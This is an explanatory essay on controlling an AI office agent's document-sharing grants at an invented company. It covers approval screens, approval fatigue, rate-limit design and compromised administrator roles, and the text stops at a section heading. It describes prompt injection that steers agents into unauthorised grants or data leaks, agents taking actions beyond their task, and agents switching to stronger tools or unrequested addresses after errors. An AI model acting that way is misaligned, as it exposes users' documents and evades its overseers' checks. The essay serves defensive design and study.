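If one service stores approvals and another stores documents, an approval can lapse between the check and the change. In Santos-Grueiro's solution, the approval service issues a short-lived permit for that exact change, and the document system uses up the permit as it makes the change. The permit should expire quickly because, once issued, it stays valid even if Priya withdraws her approval.

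### Expiry, single use and retries

In Biometric Update's *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, behavioural scientist Gleb Tsipursky suggests that approvals expire after five minutes. He worries that an approval for one payment might still be usable for another later in the same login session. An approver in a meeting can't answer within five minutes, so the company needs two time limits. A draft can wait for approval until the end of the working day, and the permit lasts five minutes after approval. Neither limit affects how long the auditor keeps access, which is set by one of the tool's arguments.

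Each permit should also work only once. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agent permissions, matches each permit to an exact operation with exact arguments. The permit is used up when the call goes out, even if the tool then fails. This is strict, but if the permit stayed valid after a failure, the agent could make the same change twice, because a call that returns an error may still have taken effect. For example, the document system might grant the access and then lose its connection before replying.

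OpenPort handles lost replies much as Vuppala's request system does, by returning the original result when the agent repeats a request. The gateway recognises the repeat by its idempotency key, a label the agent attaches to a request and reuses when it retries. If the grant definitely failed, OpenPort closes the draft, and the agent needs a new draft and a new approval.

In OpenPort's published procedure for calls that may run without review, the gateway looks up the key before it examines the rest of the request. An agent that reused a key for a different recipient could therefore receive the earlier call's success result and wrongly tell Marta that the second auditor has access, though no document would leak. The gateway should reject a reused key when the arguments differ. Zhu and colleagues had no dedicated test of retries in version 0.1.0.

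### What the approver has to see

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much the approval screen matters. They divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the screen. Each person judged 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe, which gave 960 decisions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
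|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around a stated consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of the last step, from a log to a stated consequence, is less certain. The adjusted estimate is a 7.9 percentage point fall in unsafe approvals, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. The volunteers were also unpaid and recruited through social media, and half the requests they saw were bad, a far higher share than real approvers see.

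The company's screen would show the following for Marta's request.

| Field | Marta's request | What it helps the approver notice |
|---|---|---|
| Document | Supplier contract, contract-4471, owned by Priya, with a link to open it | The wrong file, or a whole folder |
| Sensitivity | Confidential, label last checked in March | Content added since the last check |
| Recipient | auditor-12, with the full email address | Two people with similar names |
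| Outside domain | Yes, and the company has shared with this firm before | An address nobody recognises |
| Level | Read | Edit rights where reading would do |
| Duration | Until Friday at 18:00 | Access with no end date |
| Who asked | Marta, through the office agent, at 10:00 | A request that Marta knows nothing about |

The gateway fills in these fields from its own records and the document system. If the agent adds a reason, it appears separately, labelled as the agent's text. Tsipursky would also let the approver ask a question or pass the request to someone else. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that software practitioners consider whether they can undo an action, and suggests that vendors show this in the prompt. For a grant, the accurate wording is that the company can revoke access but can't retrieve copies.

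Hossain and colleagues also recommend quoting the user's original request word for word, which would be especially useful against planted text. If Marta had only written "summarise this supplier's proposal", the approver would see those words directly above a request to share a contract with a stranger, and wouldn't need technical knowledge to see the problem.

Some harmful requests look fine even then. In their example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Planted text leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary. Their approval screen therefore states that the attachment contains material built from the raw rows, and links to the steps that show this.

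Such a statement has to come from software that tracks where each file's contents came from. One such program detected 107 of 120 violations in a separate test. For violations that depended on earlier steps, its detection rate fell from 86.2% to 63.8% when some of the records were missing. If the software can't trace a file, the screen should show that, because a wrong summary presented as certain could be worse than no summary.

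### Approval fatigue

A well-designed approval screen doesn't help if the approver has stopped reading it. In its August 2026 post, NIST compares this problem to "MFA bombing", in which an attacker who has someone's password sends login prompts to their phone until they tap "approve" to stop the prompts. An agent that constantly asks for approval trains people to approve by the same reflex, even with no attacker involved.

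Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands were probably harmless, so that figure proves little by itself. But when Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session and replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, only 13.6% of them refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

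Anthropic had a reason to publish these numbers, because it was promoting an automatic check that blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose in a test environment, whereas Priya would presumably look harder at a request to share her own contract. But even if careful people caught bad requests at several times the measured rate, they would still miss many.

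People who get too many prompts also switch them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to run without asking, in 31 the prompt hadn't told the user what they needed to know, and some had both problems. Asking users to write rules in advance doesn't necessarily help either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 114 of the 140 rules people wrote just told the agent to ask later. Under those policies, agents carried out 148 actions that went beyond the task, and users had approved 133 of them when asked.

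Some companies may be concluding that approvals are only for show and dropping them. JumpCloud, which sells access-management software, reports in ITPro's *AI agents are gaining employee-level access* that a quarter of the organisations it surveyed require human review before high-risk AI actions, down from 40% six months earlier.

A better response is to ask for approval far less often. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends sending a person only the calls that no rule has already refused or allowed. Suppose the company's agent makes 2,000 changes a day, of which 40 are access grants, and the four administrators share the reviewing. If every change needed approval, each administrator would review 500 a day. At 33 seconds per review, the time with the best screen in Hossain and colleagues' study, that would take more than four and a half hours. If only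 the access grants, which are the top tier, needed approval, each administrator would review 10, which would take under six minutes and leave time to phone somebody.

Grouping related requests helps too. NIST mentions approved "flight plans" for an agent's actions as one way to reduce fatigue. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them, compared with 3% of individual prompts. People may have more opinions about plans, but they evidently read them. If Marta needs to share twelve files with the auditor, the approver should see a list of those twelve files and approve only those. Permission to share "whatever the auditor needs" would be quicker to approve but much more dangerous.

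### How often a bad request gets through

Suppose an approver wrongly accepts one bad request in ten. If an attacker makes ten attempts and each is independent of the others, the chance that the approver refuses all of them is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 35%. The chance that at least one gets through is therefore

1 − (1 − 0.1)^10 ≈ 0.65

So a reviewer who is right nine times out of ten will probably end up approving a harmful request from a persistent attacker. The table gives the same calculation for other error rates.

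| Approver's error rate | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (two independent approvers, each wrong one time in ten) | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 65% |
| 24.2% (the best screen in Hossain and colleagues' study) | 24% | 75% | 94% |

Attempts are rarely independent. Suppose Ines approves anything from a familiar audit firm and refuses everyone else, and one in ten bad requests comes from an account at such a firm. Her error rate is still 10%, but an attacker with an unfamiliar address fails all ten times, while one with a hijacked auditor's account succeeds on the first try. Averaged over such attackers, the chance of success in ten attempts is 10%, rather than the 65% it would be if attempts were independent. A refusal may also make Ines suspicious of the next request, which would lower the chance further.

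Other kinds of dependence help the attacker. The attacker learns from each refusal what to change, so the tenth request may be much more convincing than the first. A stream of requests tires the approver, and an attacker who can choose among approvers will find the least careful one. Two approvers aren't independent if they see the same misleading screen, or if each assumes the other has read it.

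The company can remove some of these advantages by sending repeated requests back to the same approver and showing the earlier refusals. It could also suspend a requester after two refusals. With a 10% error rate and independent attempts, suspension would cut the attacker's chance of getting any request approved from 65% to 19%. But in Hossain and colleagues' study, people using the best screen also refused about 14% of harmless requests. At that rate, an honest administrator who made ten requests would have a 43% chance of being suspended, so the gateway should count only refusals that the approver marks as suspicious.

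## Setting call-rate limits

Even a careful approver will accept some bad requests from a persistent attacker, so the company also limits how many grants can take effect in a given time. At present it limits only each requester's calls, with a burst of 5 that refills at 10 an hour. The total this allows depends on how the gateway counts, and one "10 an hour" limit can allow twice as many calls as another.

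### Three ways to count calls

A fixed window is the simplest method. The gateway counts each requester's calls, refuses more once the count reaches 10, and resets the count to zero at the start of each hour. Because of this reset, an attacker can make 10 calls at 9:59 and 10 more at 10:00, getting 20 grants through within two minutes without exceeding the limit in either hour.

A sliding window removes this flaw. The gateway stores the time of each accepted call and, when a new one arrives, counts those from the previous 60 minutes. The 10 calls from 9:59 still count at 10:00, so the gateway refuses any more until 10:59. Storing every time is no trouble for 10 grants, but it adds up for a tool that handles thousands of calls a minute. Busy services often estimate the count from two fixed windows instead:

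estimate = calls this hour + calls last hour × share of last hour still in the window

At 10:15, the window still covers three-quarters of the previous clock hour. If Marta made 8 calls in that hour and 4 since 10:00, the estimate is 4 + 8 × 0.75 = 10, and the gateway refuses the next call. The estimate assumes that her 8 calls were spread evenly across the hour. If she made them all at 9:50, she has made 12 calls in the past hour.

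In OpenPort, Zhu and colleagues set a default limit of 240 requests per 60 seconds and call it a fixed window. But their formula counts the requests accepted in the 60 seconds before each new one, which is a sliding window. A programmer who implemented a fixed window could let through 480 requests in a few seconds, instead of the 240 the formula allows. Either number is far too high for access grants. The default is meant to protect the server from overload and slow down anyone using a stolen key.

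The company uses the third method, a token bucket. These tokens are only units of allowance and have nothing to do with login tokens, so "credits" is a clearer word. The bucket holds at most 5 credits. Each call takes one, and the gateway refuses a call when less than a whole credit is left. A new credit arrives every six minutes until the bucket is full. The gateway has to store only the balance and the time it last updated it:

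credits now = min(b, credits then + r × hours since then)

Here b is the size of the bucket and r is the refill rate per hour. The most calls that can run in T hours follows directly. Every call uses up one credit, and a credit either was in the bucket at the start or arrived later. At most b were there at the start, and at most rT arrive in T hours, so

N(T) ≤ b + rT

With b = 5, r = 10 and T = 8, the ceiling is 5 + 10 × 8 = 85 grants in eight hours. To reach it, a requester has to start with a full bucket and use credits before the bucket refills. Over 24 hours the ceiling is 245.

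| Method | Most calls in two minutes | Most calls in eight hours | What the gateway stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window, 10 an hour | 20 | 90, if the period starts mid-hour | One count |
| Sliding window, 10 an hour | 10 | 80 | The time of each recent call |
| Token bucket, burst 5, refill 10 an hour | 5 | 85 | One balance and one time |

The bucket allows slightly more calls than the sliding window over a working day, but only half as many in the first two minutes. That seems a good tradeoff for access grants, because someone has to notice a grant before they can revoke it.

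### Whose calls to count

The gateway applies the ceiling of 85 grants to each bucket separately. If each session had its own bucket, Marta could open 20 sessions and make 20 × 85 = 1,700 grants in eight hours. An agent that restarted after an error would also get a full bucket each time. The company therefore attaches the bucket to Marta's entry in the staff directory, which stays the same however often she signs in.

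Zhu and colleagues require at least one counter for each combination of credential and network address. This has the same problem as a limit per session, because someone who used a stolen key from ten addresses would get ten allowances. They also recommend, but don't require, separate quotas for each application, workspace, tool and request type.

A limit per requester doesn't cap the company's total either. Since every employee may own documents, 2,000 people could in theory make 170,000 grants in eight hours. An attacker is unlikely to control all those accounts, but could plant text in a document that 300 employees ask the agent to summarise. If the other checks missed the text, each employee's agent might request one grant, and nobody would come near their own limit.

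| Limit on | What it contains | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| One session | An agent stuck in a loop | A new session |
| One requester | One person's account, in any number of sessions | One call from each of 300 people |
| One agent | Bad instructions or a fault in an agent that serves everybody | The same fault in a second agent |
| One tool | Heavy use of that tool | Another tool with the same effect |
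| The organisation | All of these combined | Misuse that stays below the total |

A call should run only if it is within every limit that applies to it. If the company adds the narrower tool that shares one non-confidential file with a colleague, that tool and the broader one should count toward a shared limit on grants as well as their own limits. Otherwise, an agent that reached the limit on one tool could keep making grants with the other.

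Suppose the company gives the whole organisation a bucket of 20 credits that refills at 10 an hour. The agent could then make at most 20 + 10 × 8 = 100 grants in eight hours, compared with 40 on an ordinary day. However, one account could use 85 of the 100, leaving only 15 for everyone else. An organisation-wide limit works properly only if each requester's share of it is small.

### Counting what a call exposes

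A limit on calls counts every grant as one call, even though a single call can share a folder of 3,000 files. If each call shared a folder that size, 85 calls could expose 255,000 of the company's 400,000 documents. The same limit also slows ordinary work. If Marta shares twelve separate files with the auditor, the first five go through at once, but the last goes through 42 minutes later.

The company can address this by limiting grants according to their effect. Let d(g) be the number of documents that grant g newly lets someone read, and o(g) the number of people outside the company who newly gain access to anything. The gateway keeps one bucket for each quantity. For each grant, it takes d(g) credits from the first bucket and o(g) from the second, instead of the single credit that the call limit takes. The derivation of the ceiling still works, because the gateway can't take more credits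 than a bucket holds.

Suppose each requester gets a document bucket of 50 that refills at 10 an hour. They can then expose at most 50 + 10 × 8 = 130 documents in eight hours. Sharing the folder would take 3,000 credits, so it can't run under the ordinary limit. An attacker gains nothing by splitting it up, since sharing 3,000 separate files would use as many credits. With this limit, the company could safely raise the burst on calls from 5 to 12 and let Marta's files go through together.

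Public links, folders and groups have no definite size. The gateway should treat a public link as larger than any bucket and send it through the exception process. For folders and groups, the company could either share a fixed list of files with named people or count any later additions against the original requester's limit. The fixed list is simpler and less error-prone.

### Evidence that totals help

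Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *RATION*, tested limits on individual actions and on totals as a defense against prompt injection. In their example, an agent is allowed to restart a service, and text planted in a log could make it do so so often that nobody can use the service. A rule applied to each call separately would permit every restart, because each one is legitimate on its own.

Before a task begins, a language model reads the user's request and extracts any limits in it, such as $200 per transfer or three emails in total. Ordinary code then checks each call against these limits and keeps the running totals. It also compares the run with past runs of similar tasks. Each category of task has a list of usual tools, along with thresholds for the number of tool calls, calls that change something or contact a third party, and text tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads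 and writes).

On DTap, the hardest of four benchmarks, RATION cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 38.7% to 16.5%. On the other three, at most 1.4% of attacks still succeeded. The agents also completed more of their users' tasks while under attack. On DTap, the share completed rose from 65.7% to 69.1%. Du and colleagues then switched the controls on one at a time, using the AgentDyn benchmark and the telecoms part of DTap.

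| Controls in use | Attacks that succeeded, AgentDyn | Attacks that succeeded, DTap telecoms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 42.3% |
| Rules for each action, taken from the request | 22.4% | 17.2% |
| Also totals taken from the request | 9.1% | 14.7% |
| Also the list of usual tools | 5.9% | 6.4% |
| Also thresholds from past runs | 1.4% | 6.4% |

Totals taken from the request more than halved the remaining attacks on AgentDyn but made much less difference on DTap. The thresholds from past runs helped only on AgentDyn, where the share of tasks completed under attack also fell from 63.6% to 57.3%. Most of the protection came from rules about individual actions, such as which address may receive an email.

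A limit on total calls can also block the legitimate call instead of the malicious one. If Marta asks for one grant to the auditor, a limit of one blocks a second grant triggered by planted text. But if the planted text triggers its grant first, the limit blocks the auditor's grant. Only a rule about the recipient can distinguish the two grants.

The method takes its limits from the user's request, so whoever types the request sets them. Someone who stole Marta's session could ask for 500 grants, and the extracted total would be 500. The company can therefore use totals from the request only to lower its own limits.

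### Choosing the number

Du and colleagues set each threshold at the 95th percentile of past harmless runs. Using the 80th percentile or the maximum instead hardly changed the share of attacks that succeeded. But when a run reaches a threshold, the monitor only asks the agent to reconsider and then multiplies the threshold by 1.5. A threshold of 10 calls would exceed 100 after six interventions. This may suit open-ended research tasks, where an interruption is often a false alarm, but the company needs a fixed limit for access grants.

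An organization can use its logs to choose a starting limit. Suppose they cover 60 working days for four administrators, or 240 administrator-days, and that an administrator made at most 9 grants on 95% of those days and 14 on the busiest. A daily limit of 9 per administrator would have interrupted somebody on about 12 days, roughly once a week, while a limit of 15 would have interrupted nobody.

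That is far below 85 because the company set its refill rate for a busy hour, and no administrator keeps up that pace for eight hours. A second limit of 15 grants in any 24 hours would not affect the busy hour and would cut the daily total by more than four-fifths. It should use a sliding window, since a counter that reset at midnight would allow 15 grants just before midnight and 15 more just after. The company hasn't added this limit yet, so its ceiling is still 85.

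A single limit for everybody also fits most people badly. If administrators make 16 of the 40 daily grants, the other 24 come from about 2,000 document owners, who each share something through the agent roughly once every four months. An allowance of 85 grants in eight hours is far too high for them. A burst of 3 with a refill of 1 an hour would allow 11 in the same period. No single owner has enough history to calculate a percentile, so the company would have to pool the owners' histories, much as Du and colleagues group past runs by type of task.

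Basing limits on logs assumes that the logs show honest use. If the gateway recalculated the limit every night, someone could raise it by making slightly more grants each day. A person should approve each increase, after looking at what caused it.

### Making room for a bulk task

Legitimate work can exceed a sensible limit during onboarding. Suppose 30 people join on a Monday and each needs access to 12 documents, which makes 360 grants. The bucket lets 5 through at 9:00 and the other 355 over the next 35.5 hours, so the last new employee gets access on Tuesday evening.

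A separate allowance for this one job is a better exception than raising Marta's limit for the week. Raising the limit would solve the problem, but it would also give her account a larger allowance for every other document, and somebody would have to remember to lower it again. With a separate allowance, Marta submits the 30 names and 12 documents, an approver accepts the list as a single plan, and the gateway creates a counter with 360 credits. The credits work only for the name-document pairs on the list and expire on Monday evening. If planted text leads the agent to attempt another grant partway through the job, that grant isn't on the list and has to use the ordinary allowance.

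The company might avoid most of these grants by creating a group for new employees with access to the 12 documents. Then 30 changes to the group's membership would replace 360 grants, though those changes also need a limit.

*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) measured how a hard limit affects task completion when it allows no exceptions. The system gives each step of a task a fixed budget of text tokens, based on harmless runs, and a retry or restart doesn't renew it. A step that runs out can draw on a separate reserve, which nobody can refill during the task. Under three kinds of attack designed to waste resources, agents completed between 55% and 64% of tasks with the reserve and between 21% and 31% without it. Removing the reserve would make less difference in ordinary work, where agents aren't under attack, but the result supports having a separate reserve of fixed size.

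### Taking the credit before the call runs

Limits fail when software checks them at the wrong moment. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed incidents in which agents overspent on model calls, including one that cost one user about $2,150. Khan then gave several control systems the same spending cap of about half a cent and let an agent get stuck in a retry loop.

Some calls cost far more than others, so systems that counted steps or calls didn't control spending, which reached 1,395% of the cap in the worst case. Systems that added up the cost after each call did better, but they always let one call exceed the cap before refusing the next. Khan's own software estimated the cost of each call in advance, set that amount aside, and refused any call the remaining budget couldn't cover, and it never exceeded the cap. A counter of a few lines of code did equally well with a single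 agent, so the timing of the check matters more than the particular software.

Exceeding the limit by one call matters little when the call costs a fraction of a cent, but one extra `grant_document_access` call could grant access to the 3,000-file folder. Checking in advance is also easier for grants than for model calls, because the gateway can look up in the document system how many files a folder holds. Nobody knows exactly how long a model's answer will be, so Khan's default method set aside four to six times the real cost.

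Calls that arrive together can also exceed the limit. Suppose Marta has one credit left and two of her sessions each send a grant. If the gateway reads the balance for both before subtracting anything, it runs both. Khan reproduced this with parallel agents that shared a budget. They overspent in all 30 runs without a lock on the counter and in none with one.

Chen and colleagues avoid both failures by reserving an amount before a call and settling it afterwards. For a grant, the steps would be:

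1. **Reserve.** In one indivisible operation, the gateway checks every limit that applies and takes credits from all of them, or from none.
2. **Run.** The document system makes the change.
3. **Settle.** If the grant succeeded, the credits stay spent. If the document system confirms that nothing changed, the gateway returns them. If the reply got lost, the credits stay reserved until the gateway has found out what happened.

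A retry that only fetches the result of an earlier grant shouldn't cost anything.

The company reserves credits after approval, because a draft that waited all afternoon for approval would otherwise tie up a credit. The permit for an approved change lasts five minutes, but an empty bucket takes up to six minutes to produce a credit, so the permit could expire while an approved grant waits. After approval, the gateway should therefore reserve the credit before requesting the permit.

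The company also needs a limit on drafts to protect the approver. This limit can be somewhat higher because approvers reject some drafts. OpenPort applies its limit before the gateway runs any tool code or stores a draft.

### Several servers, outages and error messages

A company that runs its gateway on three servers has to keep the counters in one place. If each server kept its own, Marta's ceiling would be 3 × 85 = 255. Khan recommends a shared quota service for budgets that span several servers, though the study didn't test one. An ordinary database can easily handle 40 grants a day. The database should use its own clock to calculate refills, because the servers' clocks may differ, and it should save the balances to disk so a restart doesn't refill every bucket.

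When the counter is unavailable, the gateway must either refuse calls or let them through unchecked. The company should refuse grants, because an hour's outage delays only about five of them, whereas letting them through would give an attacker a reason to crash the counter. Calendar lookups can continue. Websites often let requests through in the same situation, since blocking visitors is a bigger problem than serving a few extra requests.

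The refusal itself should be clear enough for a program to act on. OpenPort uses 429, the web's standard code for too many requests, together with a fixed reason and, if possible, a waiting time. For Marta's sixth call, the reply might be:

```
status:       429
code:         agent.rate_limited
message:      Grant limit reached. Tell the user and stop.
retry-after:  360 seconds
```

If a refusal doesn't include a waiting time, Zhu and colleagues want the agent's software to wait longer after each refusal and to vary the delay at random, so that many agents don't all return at once. Other failures need other codes. Replying "too many requests" during an outage would mislead anyone who read the log. A folder of 3,000 files will never fit into a bucket of 50, so that reply should direct the user to the exception process and leave out a waiting time, which would make the agent keep retrying forever.

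The wording of the error message matters because an agent may look for a way round the error. Yang and colleagues found that models often switched to more powerful tools after temporary failures. Du and colleagues tested agents on a service that returned 429 errors, and 11.1% of runs without a defence became unsafe. In such tests, an agent might try addresses nobody asked for or search more widely than the user authorised. RATION prevented all the unsafe runs, but the test was probably small, since every percentage reported is a multiple of 1/18. An instruction to stop may help, but the gateway still has to check whatever the agent tries next.

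### Attacks that fit inside the limit

A limit caps the damage from an attack without detecting or ending it. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with a tool server designed to waste an agent's resources. The server presents the job as having several stages, requires a long list of numbers with every call, and withholds the real result until the last stage. The user still gets a correct answer. In the most extreme case, average output per question rose from 87 text tokens to 57,255, about 658 times as much.

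Zhou and colleagues then capped the tokens and the number of tool calls in each session. The caps limited the worst-case cost, but even under tight caps the attack usually succeeded with most of the six models, because it used as much of the allowance as it could. They ran the attack in a simulator, on tasks that needed only one tool, so the success rates may not carry over to real deployments. Caps would probably still limit the cost there without stopping the attack, since they don't distinguish wasteful calls from useful ones.

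The effects of Chen and colleagues' budgets also varied by attack. The budgets cut token use by up to 76.9% when attackers returned huge tool outputs. They cut it by 5.1% against repeated false errors at the highest intensity, because each error used few tokens. When attackers kept adding useless text to the agent's context, the budgets cut token use by 22.5% at the highest intensity, but the agent completed only 43% of its tasks, compared with 57% without the budgets.

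Call-rate limits work better for wasted computing than for access grants. Wasted computing does more harm with every call, so a cap prevents most of it, but the first access grant may expose the file the attacker wanted. An attacker who has taken over Marta's account and makes two grants a day will never reach a limit of 85, or even 15, and only the approver or someone reading the log could notice.

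## What an attacker can do with a compromised privileged role

The role check can't stop an attacker who works through an administrator's account. It passes whether the administrator makes the call, a thief makes it using the administrator's session, or text planted in a file leads the agent to make it. The company then depends on the approver and the rate limit to contain the attack.

Approval requirements and rate limits are useless if the compromised role can approve its own requests, raise its own limits, create more administrators, or change permissions in the document system without going through the gateway.

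### Five kinds of compromise

The table assumes that approvers sign in separately, that each person has one rate limit across all sessions, and that the gateway refuses any grant without a named requester.

| What the attacker has | Role check | Approval | Rate limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta's stolen session | Passes, because she is an administrator | Holds, because the session can't approve | Holds, because all her sessions share one limit |
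| Planted text that steers Marta's agent | Passes, unless the gateway fixed the task in advance | Holds, and Marta can also refuse to confirm | Holds for each person, but the text may reach many people |
| Marta's own dishonesty | Passes | Holds less well, because colleagues trust her | Holds, but she can stay below it for months |
| The agent's leaked credential | Refuses grants, because no requester is named | Not reached | Not reached |
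| The account that edits the rules | Passes after one change | Fails, because the attacker can switch it off | Fails, because the attacker can raise it |

An attacker who steals Marta's session can request any grant she could. The approver may phone her to check, but requiring her passkey to confirm the request would stop the attacker sooner. Strong sign-in isn't enough, because an attacker can copy a token after Marta has signed in. In its guidance for Intune, a service for managing a company's laptops and phones, Microsoft recommends both phishing-resistant sign-in methods and a plan for dealing with stolen tokens.

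Planted text gives an attacker less control, since Marta has to confirm the grant and the attacker can't answer the approver's questions. But getting an agent to attempt the call may be easy. In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026) gave a simple agent running GPT-5.1 five tools and hid instructions in the files it had to read. Without defences, the agent behaved unsafely in nine of ten runs. Ten runs of a minimal agent can't establish a rate for commercial products.

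Goel also describes an attack that doesn't need a privileged account. If a company's agent has broad credentials of its own, like those of `agent-admin`, an attacker can exploit them from any employee's account. Under the intersection rule, the attacker needs the account of one of the four administrators to request grants across the workspace, or the account of a document's owner to request grants for that document.

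Dishonest administrators are harder to stop with approval. Marta can tap her own passkey, and if Ines phones her, she can give a plausible explanation. She also knows which owners are on holiday, so she can choose documents whose requests go to a colleague who has never read them. If she makes two improper requests a day over 230 working days and approvers wrongly accept one in ten, she gets 46 of her 460 requests granted without coming near the rate limit.

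An insider can also attack the approvers' accounts. Topping (2026), in *Messer North America engineer sentenced for New Jersey network sabotage*, reports that an engineer locked the company's administrators out of its network in 2023. The attack came with a demand for $750,000, and the engineer was sentenced to 32 months in prison. If Marta could disable the other three administrators' accounts, nobody else in IT could refuse her requests or revoke her grants. The gateway therefore has to refuse a grant when no approver is available, even though this is inconvenient during a real staff shortage.

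### When an agent's credential leaks

In OpenPort, Zhu and colleagues assume that some keys will leak, and list prompts, logs, code repositories and automated build systems as likely routes. They require revocation, rate limits and an audit trail even for requests that look valid.

Attackers already use credentials that belong to programs. *Storm-3168* (Weizman and Mudi, 2026) describes attacks through compromised service principals, the identities that programs use in Microsoft's Azure cloud. The attackers explored systems, deleted resources and tried to get more credentials. *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (Microsoft, 2026) describes a group that used ARTEX, an AI agent system, to speed up a supply-chain attack involving the software company ConnectWise. That attack led to the abuse of application credentials across Microsoft 365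 environments.

At the invented company, the damage depends on which credential leaks:

- **The agent's own credential** doesn't name a requester, so the gateway refuses any call to `grant_document_access`. The thief may still be able to run the nightly job that removes expired grants. If the job can remove other grants too, the thief could cut people off from their documents but couldn't read any.
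- **A token that names both Marta and the agent** passes the role check, but only for the contract, recipient and expiry date it specifies.
- **The password to a shared account such as `agent-admin`** does the most damage, because it gives the thief the same reach over every document that it gave Jonas.

If a key leaks, the company also has to revoke it at once, even though the agent may be down for a few minutes. In a routine key change, OpenPort lets the old key keep working for a while after its replacement arrives, so that the agent doesn't stop. After a leak, this overlap would let the thief keep using the stolen copy.

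### The loss in one unwatched night

Suppose a thief takes over Marta's session at 22:00 and nobody reads the log until 6:00. On-call reviewers answer requests during the night, but each request looks isolated to them. Marta's limit is 85 grants in eight hours. The company also needs to limit how many requests she can submit, and if that limit is also 85, the thief can make 85 attempts.

The average number of files exposed is

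expected loss = e × (b + rT) × f

where e is the share of bad requests that reviewers approve, T is the number of hours before someone stops the attack, and f is the number of files per grant. As before, b is the burst of 5 and r is the refill of 10 an hour. With e = 0.1 and T = 8, the average is 0.1 × 85 = 8.5 successful grants. If each covers one file, the thief gets 8.5 files.

| When someone stops the attack | Attempts | Successful grants | Files exposed, 50 per grant | Files exposed, 3,000 per grant |
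|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right after the first burst | 5 | 0.5 | 25 | 1,500 |
| After 1 hour | 15 | 1.5 | 75 | 4,500 |
| After 8 hours | 85 | 8.5 | 425 | 25,500 |
| After 24 hours | 245 | 24.5 | 1,225 | 73,500 |
| After a 64-hour weekend | 645 | 64.5 | 3,225 | 193,500 |

If no two grants cover the same file, the company would lose almost half of its 400,000 documents over a weekend in the worst case.

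Folder size matters more than detection time. An attacker who shares folders of 3,000 files and is caught within an hour exposes 4,500 files on average, while one who has the whole weekend but shares folders of 50 files exposes only 3,225. Faster detection can't reduce the loss to zero, because the first burst may be over before anyone could react. A separate limit on the number of documents, like the one in the previous section, would cap the eight-hour loss at 130 files regardless of folder size.

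The average of 8.5 holds whether or not the reviewers' mistakes are independent, but the spread of losses depends on whether they are. If they are independent, the chance that all 85 attempts fail is only about 1 in 8,000. If the reviewers all trust one familiar audit firm, as Ines did in the earlier example, one attacker in ten gets all 85 grants and the other nine get none. The company could therefore go years without a loss and then have a disastrous one.

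The estimate depends more on two other assumptions, that reviewers refuse about 76 requests in one night and that nobody becomes suspicious. If the gateway suspended Marta's account after two refusals, the average would fall from 8.5 grants to about 0.2.

The estimate also depends on the limit on submissions. Without that limit, the thief could submit 850 requests and get 85 approved, which is as many as the rate limit allows. Reviewers using the best screen in Hossain and colleagues' study took 33 seconds per request. At that speed, one person could review all 850 in just under eight hours, though probably with more than one mistake in ten. A company with no reviewers on duty at night wouldn't approve anything before morning, but the same calculation applies to a working day when nobody reads the log.

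### When the role also controls the checks

The estimate of 8.5 grants assumes that Marta's role has no power over the approver or the limits. The next table shows the result over eight hours if the role has one additional power.

| Additional power | What the attacker does with it | Successful grants in eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | Waits for reviewers to make mistakes | 8.5 on average |
| Approve its own requests | Approves every request | 85 |
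| Raise its own limits | Sends as many requests as reviewers can read | About 87 for each reviewer on duty |
| Create administrators | Requests from one account and approves from another | Up to 85 for each requesting account |
| Change permissions in the document system | Bypasses the gateway | No ceiling |

The last power is easy to overlook because every check so far applies to calls from an agent. If the document system lets administrators share files by hand, a thief with Marta's session can bypass the agent, and no approver or rate limit at the gateway will apply. The thief could even share the 1,000 documents in the board's folder, which the agent isn't allowed to share. The company has to apply the same approval and limits to sharing by hand, or stop administrators from doing it.

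Being able to create administrators is slightly less useful to an attacker at this company than the table suggests. Marta's requests go to the document's owner first, so a second administrator account can approve only requests for the roughly 20,000 documents whose owners are away. But if the company hasn't closed the password-reset route described earlier, one attacker could request access as Priya and approve it as Marta, and the gateway would count them as two people.

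The organisation owner's account has most of these powers already, so the restrictions can't protect the company from whoever controls it.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that OpenPort "does not guarantee safety against a malicious administrator" who controls the gateway and its administration service. That service issues and revokes the agents' keys, changes the policy, opens periods when calls may run without review, approves drafts and exports the logs. Someone with access to all of it could issue a new key, open a period without review and grant permissions, all without having to trick anyone. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the service to separate duties, but leave that to each organisation.

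This seems a fair limit for a specification, since any system with changeable rules has somebody who can change them. But even if a company follows OpenPort correctly, an attacker who steals one account could still defeat every check.

### A flaw that let outsiders act as administrators

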